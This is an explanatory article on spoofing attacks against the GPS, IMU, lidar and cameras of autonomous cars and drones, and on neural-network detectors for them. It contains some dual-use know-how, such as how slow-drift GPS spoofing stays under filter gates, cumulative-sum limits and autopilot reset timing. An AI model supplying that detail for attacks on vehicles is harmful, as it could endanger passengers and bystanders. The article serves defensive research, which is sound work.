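# Detecting sensor spoofing in autonomous vehicles and drones with deep learning

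## What is sensor spoofing, and what does it do to a vehicle?

Sensor spoofing is an attack that feeds a sensor a false physical signal, such as a forged radio transmission or an extra laser pulse, to make it report something untrue. It threatens self-driving cars, ground robots and drones, which researchers collectively call robotic vehicles, because these machines steer themselves by what their sensors report. The attacker only needs a way to reach the sensor from outside, not a password or access to the vehicle's computers. One defence is a detector, which is software that reads the sensor data as they arrive and raises an alarm when they look false. Many researchers now build detectors from neural networks, which learn from recorded data what genuine readings look like or how false ones differ from them. How much a detector can achieve depends on what an attacker can do to each sensor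 and how the vehicle uses the readings.

### From a reading to an action

Most robotic vehicles share one basic design. *SoK* ("systematisation of knowledge"), a survey by Xu, Han and colleagues (2022), divides it into three stages. Perception turns raw sensor data into an estimate of the vehicle's own state and its surroundings. Planning chooses a route and the next move. Control drives the motors, brakes and steering. Engineers often use "localisation" for working out the vehicle's own position and keep "perception" for finding lanes, obstacles and people.

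A car's lidar measures distances with laser pulses and returns a cloud of points with each scan. A neural network searches the cloud and draws a box around any group of points that resembles a vehicle. A tracking module links the box to boxes from earlier scans to estimate the object's speed and direction, and a prediction module projects its path a few seconds ahead. If that path crosses the car's own, the planner orders braking and the controller applies the brakes. Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026) point out in *SoK* that each module takes the output of the one before it as correct. A handful of false points in the scan can therefore make the car brake.

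A position reading goes to the state estimator, the program that combines several sensors into one estimate of position, speed and attitude (the way the vehicle tilts and points). The usual inputs are GPS, used here to mean all satellite navigation, and the inertial measurement unit (IMU), a set of accelerometers and gyroscopes that measure the vehicle's own motion. Self-driving cars need to know which lane they are in, so they also match camera or lidar data against a detailed map, according to Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*. Drones depend on the IMU to stay upright, and their innermost control loop may run 400 times a second. Most small drones rely on GPS alone to follow waypoints, stay inside permitted areas and return home, according to Sharifi, Ghazanfari and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management*.

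### How a Kalman filter predicts, compares and corrects

The state estimator is usually a Kalman filter, which repeats the same cycle many times a second. It uses its last estimate and the newest IMU readings to compute where the vehicle should be now. When another sensor delivers a reading, the filter subtracts the predicted value from it to get the residual, also called the innovation. The filter then moves its estimate part of the way towards the reading. PX4, an open-source autopilot for drones, uses the IMU only for prediction and corrects the estimate with GPS, barometer, magnetometer and other sensors.

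How far the estimate moves depends on how uncertain the prediction and the reading are. Suppose the prediction puts a drone 100 metres east of its launch point and GPS puts it at 103 metres, each with a standard deviation of 2 metres. The residual is 3 metres, and because the two are equally uncertain, the new estimate is halfway between them, at 101.5 metres. In general, the estimate moves by the fraction P / (P + R) of the residual, where P is the variance of the prediction and R is the variance of the measurement. When the prediction is much more uncertain than the measurement, this fraction is close to one and the estimate nearly matches the sensor reading.

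Before correcting its estimate, the filter also applies a test called a gate, which discards the reading if the residual exceeds a set number of standard deviations. In the example, the residual has a standard deviation of √(P + R), or about 2.8 metres, so a gate at five standard deviations would discard any GPS position more than about 14 metres from the prediction. This gate is the vehicle's first built-in protection against false readings. It is rather wide, so a false reading 10 metres from the prediction would pass and pull the estimate 5 metres towards the false position.

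### What each sensor can falsely report

A GPS receiver works out its position from the signals of several satellites, and civilian signals carry nothing that proves where they came from. An attacker can therefore transmit forged signals strong enough that the receiver loses the real ones and follows the forgeries. Xu and colleagues report that a drone whose false position lies in a no-fly zone may land on the spot, and that a car whose reported position shifts slightly and continuously may follow correct directions to the wrong destination. Zhang and colleagues review other experiments in which false positions sent a self-driving car off the road. Spoofed GPS can also distort the lidar point cloud in cars that use GPS to correct lidar data for their own movement.

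An IMU's accelerometers and gyroscopes contain tiny mechanical structures, and sound near their resonant frequencies can shake them so that the sensor reports motion where there is none. Electromagnetic interference can have a similar effect. Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) explain in *SoK* that when the controller tries to cancel this false motion, its corrections disturb the vehicle, sometimes violently, and a drone may fall. Gyroscope errors can also accumulate, because the vehicle calculates its heading by adding up the measured rate of turn over time. However, flight controllers barely respond to most oscillations above roughly 5 hertz, so much acoustic interference does not affect the drone's motion.

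An attacker can spoof lidar by sending light pulses timed to resemble the sensor's own echoes. The false points may form a ghost vehicle or mask a real one. A ghost makes the car brake hard, which risks a rear-end collision, while a masked object makes it drive on. Many vehicles also use lidar for localisation, so false points make their position estimates drift. Ghosts close to the car are the hardest to produce because a near object returns a dense pattern of points. Zhang and colleagues judge that convincing ghosts within 5 metres remain difficult to produce against modern sensors. A more distant ghost can still affect the car if it persists, because the prediction module may extend its track into the car's path.

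Cameras can be attacked in more ways than any other sensor. Strong light, infrared light and lasers can distort the image, causing the vehicle to misread a traffic light or misjudge a distance. A projector can display an image of an object on a road or wall. Many drones use a downward-facing camera to measure their drift from the apparent motion of the ground. Projected light can create false landmarks that stay still, so the drone drifts while its estimate remains steady. Sound can also interfere with the motion sensors in a camera's stabiliser, blurring the image so that the network misses or misidentifies objects.

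A manufacturer cannot simply shield a sensor against forged satellite signals or false lidar echoes, because the sensor must receive signals of the same kind to work. A gyroscope does not need to receive sound, however, so shielding, filtering or a different mounting can at least reduce the effect of an acoustic attack.

### Jamming, hacking and printed patches

Jamming blocks a sensor or radio link instead of falsifying its data. Xu and colleagues leave it out of their survey because it gives the attacker little control over what the vehicle does and is comparatively easy to notice. A vehicle that loses GPS can detect the loss and switch to its other sensors. According to Sharifi and colleagues, a drone that loses its command link hovers, flies home or lands, depending on its configuration. Under spoofing, plausible readings keep arriving, so they may not trigger any of these emergency routines.

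Attackers can also target a vehicle's software or communications. Someone who breaks into a drone's wireless link can alter commands or telemetry without touching any sensor. Encryption and authentication are the obvious defenses, but they do not help against spoofing, because the sensor's data is false before it can be encrypted. Experiments do not always keep the two kinds of attack separate. In the 2020 workshop paper *Security Analysis against Spoofing Attacks for Distributed UAVs*, Kim, Nalluri and colleagues study spoofing but assume that a malicious software library on the drone changes the GPS and inertial values. This may make no difference to a detector that receives only those values, but it removes the physical limits that a real transmitter or loudspeaker would impose on the attacker.

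Surveys disagree on whether printed patches count as camera spoofing. These are stickers with a computed pattern that can make an image network overlook a car or misread a stop sign. Xu and colleagues list them under camera spoofing, as do many papers. Xiao and colleagues exclude them because the pattern exploits no weakness in the sensor. Their reasoning seems right, because the camera records the sticker accurately and the error arises in the network that interprets the image. The distinction affects detection. A test of whether an image is a genuine recording will accept an image of a patched sign, while comparing the camera's list of objects with the lidar's may catch both a patch and a blinding laser. An image of a pedestrian projected onto the road is harder to classify, since the camera records that light accurately too, yet most authors call it spoofing. Scores for "camera spoofing"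 therefore mean little unless the reader knows which of these attacks the test included.

### Precision and continuity

A false sensor reading does harm only if its effects persist through every later stage of processing. Zhang and colleagues reviewed 121 papers, from a search covering 2015 to 2025, to trace how errors pass through these stages. For each attack, they drew a graph whose nodes are errors, such as a ghost object, a wrong position estimate or a needless braking command. The arrows between nodes show the conditions under which one error causes the next. They also graded the errors on several properties, two of which limit attackers most.

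Precision is how exactly the attacker can induce the intended error. At low precision, the error is uncontrolled; at medium precision, the attacker aims for a particular error but with considerable uncertainty; at high precision, the attacker controls the error exactly and reliably. Weather, lighting, sensor noise and objects in the way all reduce precision. Attackers also rarely know the victim's exact sensors, algorithms and current state, which reduces it further. The usual precision of GPS spoofing is estimated to be on the level of metres. Some published attacks look stronger than they are because they assume knowledge that a distant attacker is unlikely to have, such as the victim's own lidar data, which one attack uses to compute its false GPS signal.

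Continuity is how long the attacker can sustain the error. The low grade means a single frame (one image or one lidar scan), the middle grade means several frames without consistent success, and the high grade means every frame. An attack that succeeds in fewer than 90 per cent of frames cannot score above the middle grade. Even at a 90 per cent success rate, an attack would get through ten frames in a row only about 35 per cent of the time if frames were independent. Continuity matters because Kalman filters and tracking modules absorb brief faults. A tracker keeps an object on its list through a few missed detections, so an attacker who wants a car to disappear has to hide it repeatedly.

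Both limits produce errors that a detector can look for. A ghost vehicle that the attacker cannot place exactly may appear in front of a wall without the gap in the point cloud that a solid object leaves behind it. A ghost that the attacker cannot sustain appears and vanishes, or moves farther between two scans than any car could drive. Consistency checks look for such contradictions by testing whether readings agree with one another, with earlier readings or with physical law. They work best on data from before the tracking stage, because the tracker bridges gaps that would have revealed the ghost. In the graphs of Zhang and colleagues, tracking can raise an error from middle to high continuity in this way.

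According to Zhang and colleagues, an imperfect attack is detectable only to the extent that its errors differ from ordinary variation in sensor data. That variation is large: a real car half hidden by a hedge also flickers in lidar data, and the position reported by a real GPS receiver also jumps among tall buildings.

The grades are expert judgements, not measurements. Two specialists graded each attack separately and then settled their differences. Another 15 specialists each reviewed the graph of a paper they had written or knew well. At least 90 per cent of these reviewers found the graph correct or largely correct on each of six aspects of correctness, but only 53 per cent approved of its treatment of uncertainty. The survey also excludes vehicles in which a single network maps sensor data directly to driving commands, so its account of how errors spread may not apply to them.

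In one count of 59 attacks on object detection or localisation, researchers had tested only 4 against a system that used sensor fusion, which combines several sensors into one estimate. A car that loses an object from its lidar data may still find it with the camera, in which case the attack fails. Khan and colleagues reviewed 48 studies of attacks on car perception and also found that researchers mostly attack one sensor in isolation. Even without fusion, a real vehicle can be harder to fool than a laboratory pipeline. The open-source driving system Apollo, for instance, may skip motion prediction for objects that are not moving fast enough, which would defeat an attack that relied on a false forecast for a parked car.

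Fusion does not solve the problem. Xiao and colleagues report that Shen and colleagues spoofed the GPS of a localisation system that also used lidar and an IMU. When the lidar and IMU estimates were both highly uncertain, the false GPS position dominated the result. This follows from the correction formula, in which a large P gives the GPS reading nearly full weight. The count of 4 in 59 therefore leaves the danger of most published attacks unknown. A detector that catches one of the other 55 may be preventing a crash, or it may be stopping an attack that fusion would have made harmless anyway.

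### Why the built-in checks are not enough

State estimators already use a residual and a gate to reject suspect readings, but the rejection may be only temporary. An estimate that relies on the IMU alone grows worse by the second, so a long disagreement between GPS and prediction usually means that the prediction is wrong. Engineers have built that assumption into autopilot software. ArduPilot's filter discards GPS readings that fail the gate, but after about 7 seconds of disagreement it resets its position and speed to the GPS values, according to ArduPilot's *EKF Failsafe* documentation. This is sensible for a passing fault, but it lets an attacker who keeps transmitting control the position estimate after a short delay.

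PX4 offers more protection, partly to guard against malicious signals, according to its documentation. In the default mode, the filter still resets to GPS after a long disagreement if it has no other source of position. A second mode, meant for places where GPS may fail permanently, avoids the reset as long as the drone has another source of position or velocity, such as an airspeed sensor or a downward-facing camera. Neither mode can recognise a false position when the drone starts up, because the filter has no earlier estimate to compare it with. The operator has to notice that the drone is in the wrong place on the map.

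The gate also assumes that the IMU's prediction is sound, so a faulty IMU can make it reject accurate readings from other sensors. In an example from PX4's documentation that involves no attacker, heavy vibration corrupts the predicted height, and the filter then rejects the correct barometer reading. Deliberate interference with an IMU can have the same effect. An attacker who moves the GPS position gradually, in what researchers call a slow-drift attack, may never produce a residual large enough for the gate to reject.

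Tightening the gate or the alarm threshold also has drawbacks. ArduPilot has a separate failsafe that by default lands the aircraft when at least two of three measures of disagreement, for compass, position and velocity, stay above a threshold for one second. According to ArduPilot, a low threshold may force a landing during aggressive manoeuvres, while a high one lets the aircraft fly further off course before the failsafe responds. Kim and colleagues attribute this difficulty to the filter, which needs an accurate model of the vehicle and of the sensor noise. When the vehicle's motion is strongly nonlinear, the residual can change without any attack. They argue that engineers designed the filter to clean up noisy readings, and that spoofing detection belongs in a separate program.

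A program separate from the position filter can examine a series of readings together, learn how residuals behave in ordinary manoeuvres, and check lidar objects and camera images that never pass through the filter. But it can still raise false alarms. Kim and colleagues trained a small neural network on simulated drone flights to predict the drone's next position, and counted any error above 1 metre as an anomaly. The average error was 0.33 metres, but the network raised false alarms when the drone switched to lift-off and to landing.

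## How is a neural spoofing detector built and trained?

Most neural spoofing detectors follow the same steps. The software aligns all sensor readings in time, cuts the record into windows (short runs of consecutive readings), rescales the numbers and passes each window to a neural network. It then computes a score from the network's output and raises an alarm if the score exceeds a set threshold. The drone detector of Kim and colleagues, for example, uses its prediction error as the score. Detectors differ mostly in what the network learns from, which also determines how they respond to attacks nobody has recorded before.

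### Preparing the readings

A drone's IMU may deliver hundreds of readings a second and its GPS receiver only a few, so the software resamples every stream to a common rate. *AeroTSBoost* (2026) aligned 87 channels from 1,389 real drone flight logs at 10 readings a second. *RACF* (Tsai, Rastgoftar and Hariri, 2026) recorded data from a depth camera, a lidar and the vehicle's own motion at about 50 readings a second on a small test car. The rate limits what a detector can recognise. Ten readings a second cannot faithfully represent an oscillation faster than 5 hertz, and sound can shake a gyroscope much faster than that.

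Timing errors can look like spoofing. A car moving at 15 metres per second covers 1.5 metres in a tenth of a second. If its lidar's time stamps are wrong by a tenth of a second, the lidar and camera readings of the distance to a parked car will differ by 1.5 metres, even though both sensors measure correctly. Shahriar, Al Barat and colleagues (2026) warn in *Detecting Temporal Misalignment Attacks in Multimodal Fusion for Autonomous Driving* that an attacker can degrade camera-lidar fusion merely by delaying one of the data streams.

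The next step is to cut the record into windows. The drone fault detector in *TGTV* (2026) classifies 40 readings at a time, or 4 seconds of flight, and starts a new window every half second. The windows in *AeroTSBoost* hold 96 readings and start 8 readings apart, which yields 218,537 windows. Neighbouring windows therefore share 88 readings. If a random split puts one in the training set and the other in the test set, the network is tested largely on readings it was trained on, and this leakage inflates its scores.

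A longer window gives the network more evidence, but an attack takes longer to fill it. In *Towards Intrusion Detection Systems for RPL-based IoT Networks using Foundation Models*, Lunderbye, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) tested different window lengths on simulated attacks against a network of small wireless devices. The average F1 score, a measure of detection quality between 0 and 1, rose from 0.741 with windows of 25 readings to 0.875 with 100, then fell slightly with 200. The spacing between windows affected the score much less. In their main setting, they gave a partly filled window the attack's label if more than 30 per cent of its readings came from the attack. Such rules affect the published score because windows at the start of an attack are often ambiguous.

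Normalisation brings the channels to comparable sizes so that those with large numbers don't dominate training. Kim and colleagues converted GPS coordinates to metres from the launch point and scaled every channel to the range from 0 to 1. Many other researchers subtract each channel's mean and divide by its standard deviation. They should compute both values from the training data alone, as Lunderbye and colleagues did, because values computed from the whole record contain information about the test set.

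Some data need more than rescaling. In *Deep Sequence-to-Sequence Models for GNSS Spoofing Detection*, Zelinka, Kost and Hrúz (2025) used the receiver's measured distances to satellites orbiting about 20,000 kilometres up. Signs of spoofing are small fluctuations in these large values, so they gave the network the second difference, which is the change in the change from one reading to the next and roughly follows the vehicle's acceleration. They then compressed large values with a logarithm and added a 0 or 1 to indicate whether each satellite was in view. Taking the second difference brings out sudden irregularities but makes steady drift harder to detect. A false position that moves away at constant speed alters the second difference mainly when the drift starts and stops, so the network must detect those moments or very faint traces between them.

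### Learning from labelled attacks

A classifier learns from windows that carry a label: 0 for normal, 1 for attack. For each window it outputs a number p between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability of an attack. Training changes the network's internal weights in many small steps to reduce a loss, which is a number that grows as the output gets worse. Classifiers normally use the cross-entropy loss, where y is the label:

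loss = −[y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)]

The loss for an attack window reduces to −ln p, where p is the detector's output. An output of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11, while an output of 0.1 gives 2.3, so confident mistakes increase the loss far more than hesitant ones.

The network can be very small. The GPS classifier in *Receiver-Domain Behavioral Probing for Backdoor-Resilient Federated GPS Spoofing Detection in UAV Networks* (2026) takes ten measures of signal quality as input and has 3,329 weights. The paper mainly addresses poisoned training data, which an attacker has altered so that the detector will miss certain spoofed signals.

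Labelled attacks are harder to get than computing power because recordings of real spoofing are rare. Zelinka and colleagues therefore simulated more than 67,000 sequences of the satellite signals an aircraft would receive while landing. In each training step, the network received the same sequence with and without an attack, so the attack was the only difference between the two. Real recordings cannot provide such pairs. But the network learns only the attacks that the simulator can produce, and Zelinka and colleagues acknowledge that their detector still needs to be studied in real use.

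A classifier may well detect an unfamiliar attack that shares a trace with the training attacks, such as a jump when the false signal takes over. If the attack leaves a different trace, the classifier's output can be close to 0, because the cross-entropy loss puts no constraint on windows unlike any in the training set. *Sensor Defense In-Software (SDI)* (2019), an early comparison of detectors for position sensors, lists this dependence on known attacks as a possible shortcoming of classifiers and considers training on normal readings alone as an alternative.

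### Learning to predict the next reading

A forecaster takes recent readings and predicts the next one. It trains on normal data, usually with the mean squared error as its loss:

loss = (1/n) Σ (x_t − x̂_t)²

Here x_t is the actual reading, x̂_t is the prediction and n is the number of predictions. In operation, the detector checks the residual as a Kalman filter does, but its predictions come from a network trained on examples of the vehicle's behaviour rather than from equations of motion.

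Mohammadi, Ahmari and colleagues (2025), in *GPS Spoofing Attack Detection in Autonomous Vehicles Using Adaptive DBSCAN*, built such a forecaster for a car. Its input is 40 numbers, made up of ten consecutive readings each of speed, the sine and cosine of the heading, and the time between readings. Two hidden layers turn these into a predicted displacement in two directions, which the software compares with the displacement according to GPS. They trained the network on 70 per cent of 120,000 samples from real drives around San Francisco and tested it on the rest. Their loss was the mean absolute error, which gives a few large errors less weight in training than the squared error would. An error of 4 metres counts 4 times as much as an error of 1 metre, instead of 16 times.

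The choice of inputs matters more than the choice of loss function. Mohammadi and colleagues predict the car's movement from its speedometer and gyroscope, so false GPS data cannot affect the prediction. Uncrewed Systems' *Securing GNSS with AI* describes a model that predicts a drone's next five positions from the last five seconds of flight data, including earlier positions. If those positions are already false, the prediction can follow the spoofed path, and the residual shrinks.

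A forecaster needs no examples of attacks and can flag any attack, known or unknown, that makes the sensor reading differ enough from the prediction. It also flags anything else that causes such a difference, including a gust, a failing sensor or a manoeuvre missing from the training flights.

### Learning to reproduce normal data

An autoencoder also trains on normal data, but its task is to reproduce its own input. One half of the network, the encoder, compresses the window into fewer numbers, and the other half, the decoder, tries to restore the original. Because the compressed version cannot hold every detail, the network has to rely on regularities in normal data, and it usually restores unfamiliar windows less well. The reproduction error of a window serves both as the training loss and as the score. *Early Fault Detection on CMAPSS with Unsupervised LSTM Autoencoders* (2026), a study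 of engine data, gives the usual formula for s sensors and w readings per sensor:

E = (1/(s·w)) Σ_i Σ_j (x_ij − x̂_ij)²

In the 2019 paper *Auto-encoding Robot State against Sensor Spoofing Attacks*, Rivera, Lagraa and colleagues trained an autoencoder on lidar data from simulated robots exploring a house. The lidar made 6 scans a second, each measuring 720 distances, and the autoencoder's window held the last 100 scans, or about 17 seconds. The encoder had three recurrent networks, which carry a memory from one reading to the next. They covered the last 10, 20 and 100 scans to catch both sudden and gradual changes. The detector raised an alarm when the reproduction error differed from its average on normal data by more than three standard deviations.

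They tested ten kinds of false data in the house and in an unfamiliar maze, with four degrees of compression. The detector raised an alarm in 59 of the 80 trials. It detected rotated scans and scans full of zeros within 20 readings. It never detected a repeated copy of the last scan, because a robot standing still produces the same pattern and the training data contained many such pauses. Only the version with the least compression detected a slow-drift attack, and it needed 85 scans in the house and 90 in the maze, or 14 to 15 seconds. The reproduction error returned to normal once false scans had filled the window. The alarm therefore marked the beginning of an attack, and the robot had to treat its lidar as unreliable until someone restored the robot to a safe state.

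*Sensor Defense In-Software (SDI)* describes the same weakness more generally. An attacker who can freely choose the sensor's values can replay genuine old readings, which contain no anomaly. Rivera and colleagues suggest adding a second source of information, such as a sensor that reports whether the robot is moving. The autoencoder could then learn how the two sources normally vary together, and an unchanging lidar scan from a moving robot would stand out.

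More recent autoencoders still have trouble with ordinary manoeuvres. In *When Uncertainty Leads to Unsafety* (2025), a study of drone flights, the reproduction error peaked whenever a drone turned at a waypoint or switched flight mode, so the researchers averaged the error over four consecutive windows before judging it. An autoencoder's training data must cover the whole range of normal operation, which may take longer to collect than examples of a few attacks.

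### Starting from a pretrained model

Since about 2024, developers have also been able to start from a large network already trained on time series from many fields. Some of these models learn to forecast. MOMENT, a general-purpose time-series model, learns to fill in hidden stretches of a series by minimizing the squared error, according to *Rethinking Zero-Shot Time Series Classification* (2026). Mantis, a model designed for classification, learns to produce similar internal representations for two altered copies of the same series and different ones for different series.

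A developer can then use the pretrained model in two ways, both described in *MantisV2* (2026). One is to leave the pretrained weights unchanged and train a separate classifier on the model's representation of each window. The other is to attach a classifying layer and train the whole network further. Lunderbye and colleagues left MOMENT's weights unchanged and trained only a final layer, which contained 23,045 of about 35.4 million weights. This reduces the labelled data and computing time needed for training, but the vehicle must still run the whole model, which took 7.8 milliseconds per window on the researchers' computer.

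Such a detector still needs labelled attacks to train its last layer and, like any classifier, has difficulty detecting attacks outside its training set. Better representations of time series may help it generalise, but they do not guarantee it. The model may also process every channel separately, as *MantisV2* does by default. The small classifier alone must then learn to detect contradictions between GPS and IMU data, which are often the best evidence of spoofing.

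A pretrained forecaster can work without further training. Anand, Nguyen and Pappas (2026), in *Attack Detection using Time Series Foundation Models*, used Google's TimesFM to predict sensor readings and tested the residuals for attacks. Their program leaves any reading that raises an alarm out of the history TimesFM uses to make predictions, so obviously false readings do not distort later predictions. A drift too small to raise an alarm still enters the history. They tested the method on simulations of a mass on a spring and a power grid, and Lunderbye and colleagues' trials concerned wireless networks, so neither study shows how well pretrained models recognise spoofed vehicle sensors.

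Tsai and colleagues put a pretrained model on a vehicle, but for a different task. They combined Amazon's forecaster Chronos with a trained layer of only 921 weights, which corrects false distances from the depth camera. The system uses a simple comparison between camera and lidar to determine when to apply the correction.

### Turning a residual into an alarm

Like the Kalman filter's gate, many detectors measure a residual in standard deviations. They divide it by σ, its standard deviation in normal operation, and square the result:

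d² = r² / σ²

For several measurements, the formula becomes d² = rᵀ Σ⁻¹ r, where r is the list of residuals and Σ is their covariance matrix, which records how much each varies and how they vary together. If the residuals from genuine readings follow a bell curve, d² follows a chi-square distribution, so a table gives the threshold for any chosen false alarm rate. With one measurement, d² exceeds 6.63 for only 1 per cent of genuine readings.

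Suppose a car's wheel sensors measure a speed of 15 metres per second, so it should move 15 metres in the next second. The residual normally has a standard deviation of 1.5 metres. If GPS reports a displacement of 19 metres, the residual is 4 metres and d² is 16 / 2.25, or 7.1, which raises an alarm. If GPS reports 17 metres, the residual is 2 metres and d² is only 1.8, which does not raise an alarm, so a careful attacker would choose the smaller error.

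The chi-square threshold gives the intended false alarm rate only when its assumptions are met. In the mass-and-spring trial, Anand and colleagues set the thresholds of two detectors for a false alarm rate of 0.5 per cent. The detector with TimesFM achieved that rate, while the one with a conventional model of the system had a rate of 2.8 per cent.

Reproduction errors seldom follow a bell curve, so many developers read the threshold directly from normal data:

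τ = the (1 − α) quantile of the scores of normal windows

Here α is the false alarm rate that the developer accepts. With 10,000 normal windows and α at 1 per cent, τ is roughly the 9,900th-lowest score. The drone fault detector in *Unsupervised Maneuver-Aware Acoustic Fault Detection for Autonomous Drones* (2026) uses the 95th percentile, so about 5 per cent of normal windows trigger false alarms. A detector that processes two windows a second would then raise about six false alarms a minute. *A Joint Reconstruction-Triplet Loss Autoencoder Approach Towards Unseen Attack Detection* (2025), which deals with attacks on vehicle networks, uses the 99th percentile.

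The normal windows used to set the threshold should come from data that the network has not trained on. A network usually reproduces its training data better than new data, so a threshold based on the training set tends to be too low and to raise more false alarms than intended. The drone fault detector's threshold is based on data held out from training. The vehicle-network detector and the engine study both base theirs on the training set. The engine study's threshold is the mean error plus a multiple of the standard deviation, for instance 2.5.

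Mohammadi and colleagues set their thresholds at the largest errors in their clean data, 1.79 metres for displacement and 2.91 metres per second for speed. This produces no false alarms on those data, but it lets a single unusual reading determine a threshold. In simulation, they shifted the GPS position 101 times by 1.41 metres each, which moved the car more than 140 metres without crossing the displacement threshold. They then added a second threshold at five standard deviations from a running mean, which the program updates only with readings it classifies as normal. This threshold caught the shifts, presumably because it was tighter than 1.41 metres. However, it is still applied to each reading separately, so a slower drift could go undetected.

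### Adding up small errors

The cumulative sum test, a standard method that is much older than neural detectors, adds up residuals that are each too small to raise an alarm:

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + |r_t|/σ − k)

The sum S_t starts at zero. Each reading adds the size of its residual in standard deviations, minus an allowance k for ordinary noise. The maximum keeps the sum from falling below zero, so a long run of small residuals cannot offset the large ones from a later attack. The detector raises an alarm when S_t exceeds a limit h.

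In the car example, a residual of 2 metres is 1.33 standard deviations. With k = 1, each such reading adds 0.33 to the sum, ignoring noise. The sum reaches a limit of h = 3 after nine readings and exceeds it on the tenth. The test detects an error that the single-reading test would have missed, but it takes ten seconds, by which time the GPS position is 20 metres wrong.

The test's usefulness depends on k and the alarm limit. Under ordinary noise, |r_t|/σ averages about 0.8, so the sum tends to fall back to zero with k = 1 but would grow without any attack if k were below 0.8. An error accumulates steadily only if it raises the average above k, so an attacker who keeps the error small enough can continue for a long time. A limit of 3 is too low for real use because, at one reading a second, noise alone would push the sum past it every few minutes. Raising the limit reduces these false alarms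 but delays the alarm in a real attack.

Recent detectors combine this idea with neural networks. In *High-Order Liquid Evidence Modeling for Continuous and Subtle GNSS Spoofing Detection*, Sabir, Pang and Ashraf (2026) compute the squared residual between GPS and the car's other motion sensors, subtract its normal level and a margin, and keep a running sum that cannot fall below zero. The network receives this sum, the current residual and its rate of change. The detector raises an alarm only after the network's output exceeds a threshold for several readings in a row. In *Learning-based Detection of GPS Spoofing Attack for Quadrotors* (2025), the network receives the sequence of residuals directly and learns how to weigh them. This network did better than the cumulative sum test on most measures.

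### Measuring performance

Every decision by a detector has one of four outcomes. An alarm is either a true positive (TP) during an attack or a false positive (FP) in normal operation, and silence is either a false negative (FN) or a true negative (TN). Most published figures are ratios of these counts:

- Recall, or sensitivity, is TP / (TP + FN), the share of attacks caught.
- Precision is TP / (TP + FP), the share of alarms that are right.
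- The F1 score is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). It is high only if both are high.
- The false alarm rate is FP / (FP + TN), the share of normal windows wrongly flagged. Specificity is 1 minus this rate.
- Accuracy is the share of all decisions that are right.

Zelinka and colleagues' best network had an error rate of 0.16 per cent, with 0.05 per cent false alarms and 0.11 per cent missed detections. Since these add up to the total, they must be shares of all readings. About 22 per cent of the test readings were false, so for every 10,000 readings the network caught 2,185 of 2,196 false ones and wrongly flagged 5 of 7,804 genuine ones. That gives a recall of 99.5 per cent, a precision of 99.8 per cent and an F1 score of 99.6 per cent. As a share of false readings alone, the missed detections rise from 0.11 per cent to about 0.5 per cent, or one in 200.

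A detector that never raised an alarm would have been 78 per cent accurate on the same data. Precision also depends on how common attacks are, and it drops sharply where they are much rarer than in the test.

The ratios also describe the detector at only one threshold. To compare detectors across all thresholds, researchers plot recall against the false alarm rate and measure the area under the curve (AUROC or AUC). The area equals the probability that a randomly chosen attack window scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect separation. Sabir and colleagues report 0.9932 on their main set of car data. A high value means good thresholds exist for the test data, but the developer still has to find one without seeing the attacks.

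Simple arithmetic shows that some published results contain errors. Accuracy must lie between sensitivity and specificity, but Mohammadi and colleagues report an accuracy of 98.38 per cent for the small repeated shifts, which is lower than both the sensitivity of 100 per cent and the specificity of 99.18 per cent. Rivera and colleagues report a true positive rate of 99 per cent and a false negative rate of 10 per cent, although the two should add up to 100. Their detection times for each attack are a better guide to what the autoencoder could do than these rates.

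None of these ratios measures how long detection takes, although the vehicle keeps moving while the detector gathers evidence. *Time series data-driven UAV sensor attack detection* (Chen, Zhou and Xue, 2026) reports a peak F1 score of 99.71 per cent for attacks that add a constant error to a drone's sensors. For slow drift, it also reports the detection delay, which a separate trend test reduced from 119 time steps to 39.

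## How do neural networks recognise false GPS positions?

A false GPS position can conflict with the radio signals behind it, with the vehicle's own motion, or with the scene its camera records. A detector needs at least one of these sources of evidence, and the choice of source affects which attacks it can catch more than the choice of network does. Chen's *Survey of Detection Techniques for GPS Spoofing in Connected Vehicles* sorts detectors by method into signal processing, machine learning, anomaly detection, cryptography and sensor fusion. These categories overlap, so a neural network that compares GPS with a speedometer belongs to machine learning, anomaly detection and sensor fusion.

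### The signal at the receiver

For each satellite, a receiver measures how long the signal took to arrive and converts the delay into an apparent distance, the pseudorange. Zelinka and colleagues write it as

ρ = d + b + ξ + σ

Here d is the true distance to the satellite, b is the error of the receiver's clock expressed as a distance, ξ is noise that changes slowly with the atmosphere, and σ is noise that varies from one reading to the next. The clock error is the same for all satellites, but each has its own noise.

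To take over a receiver unnoticed, an attacker has to imitate these terms for every satellite at once. The attacker must estimate the receiver's position, the time and the slow noise, and each estimate will be slightly wrong. If the position estimate is 5 metres off, the false track begins 5 metres from the true one, and each pseudorange jumps by an amount that depends on the satellite's direction. A timing error of 10 nanoseconds adds 3 metres to every pseudorange, which looks like a jump in the receiver's clock. A network can learn to recognise such jumps if it is trained on enough examples.

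Zelinka and colleagues produced the examples with a program that places a landing aircraft at a random location on Earth and simulates one of two attacks. In a targeted attack, the false position moves smoothly away from one aircraft's true path until it is 300 to 1,000 metres off. In a regional attack, every receiver in an area gets the same false signals, so the attacker has to estimate almost nothing, but the position jumps when the attack begins and when it ends. The attacks last 100 to 568 seconds.

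They trained two kinds of network on these data. The first was an LSTM (long short-term memory), a common type of recurrent network. The second was an attention network, the type behind modern language models. It computes a weight for every earlier reading and forms a weighted average, so a reading from minutes ago can count as much as the latest one. Each network had an early-fusion version, which takes all pseudoranges as a single input, and a late-fusion version, which processes each satellite's series separately and combines the results at the end. The table shows the share of all readings that each version misclassified.

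| Network | Targeted attacks | Regional attacks | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention, early fusion | 0.31% | 0.03% | 0.16% |
| LSTM, early fusion | 0.44% | 0.01% | 0.21% |
| Attention, late fusion | 0.46% | 0.26% | 0.35% |
| LSTM, late fusion | 0.70% | 0.26% | 0.47% |

Early fusion did better with both networks, probably because it lets the first layer compare satellites with one another. Every version made fewer errors on regional attacks, although Zelinka and colleagues had expected more. The likely reason is that the networks can detect the jumps at the start and end of these attacks. A receiver switched on in the middle of a regional attack would show no first jump, so these figures may understate the errors for a drone that takes off inside a spoofed area.

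The simulation covers only the attacks that the program can produce, and it keeps the aircraft on its true path. In a real attack, the autopilot would react to the false position, and the pseudoranges would change as the aircraft moved.

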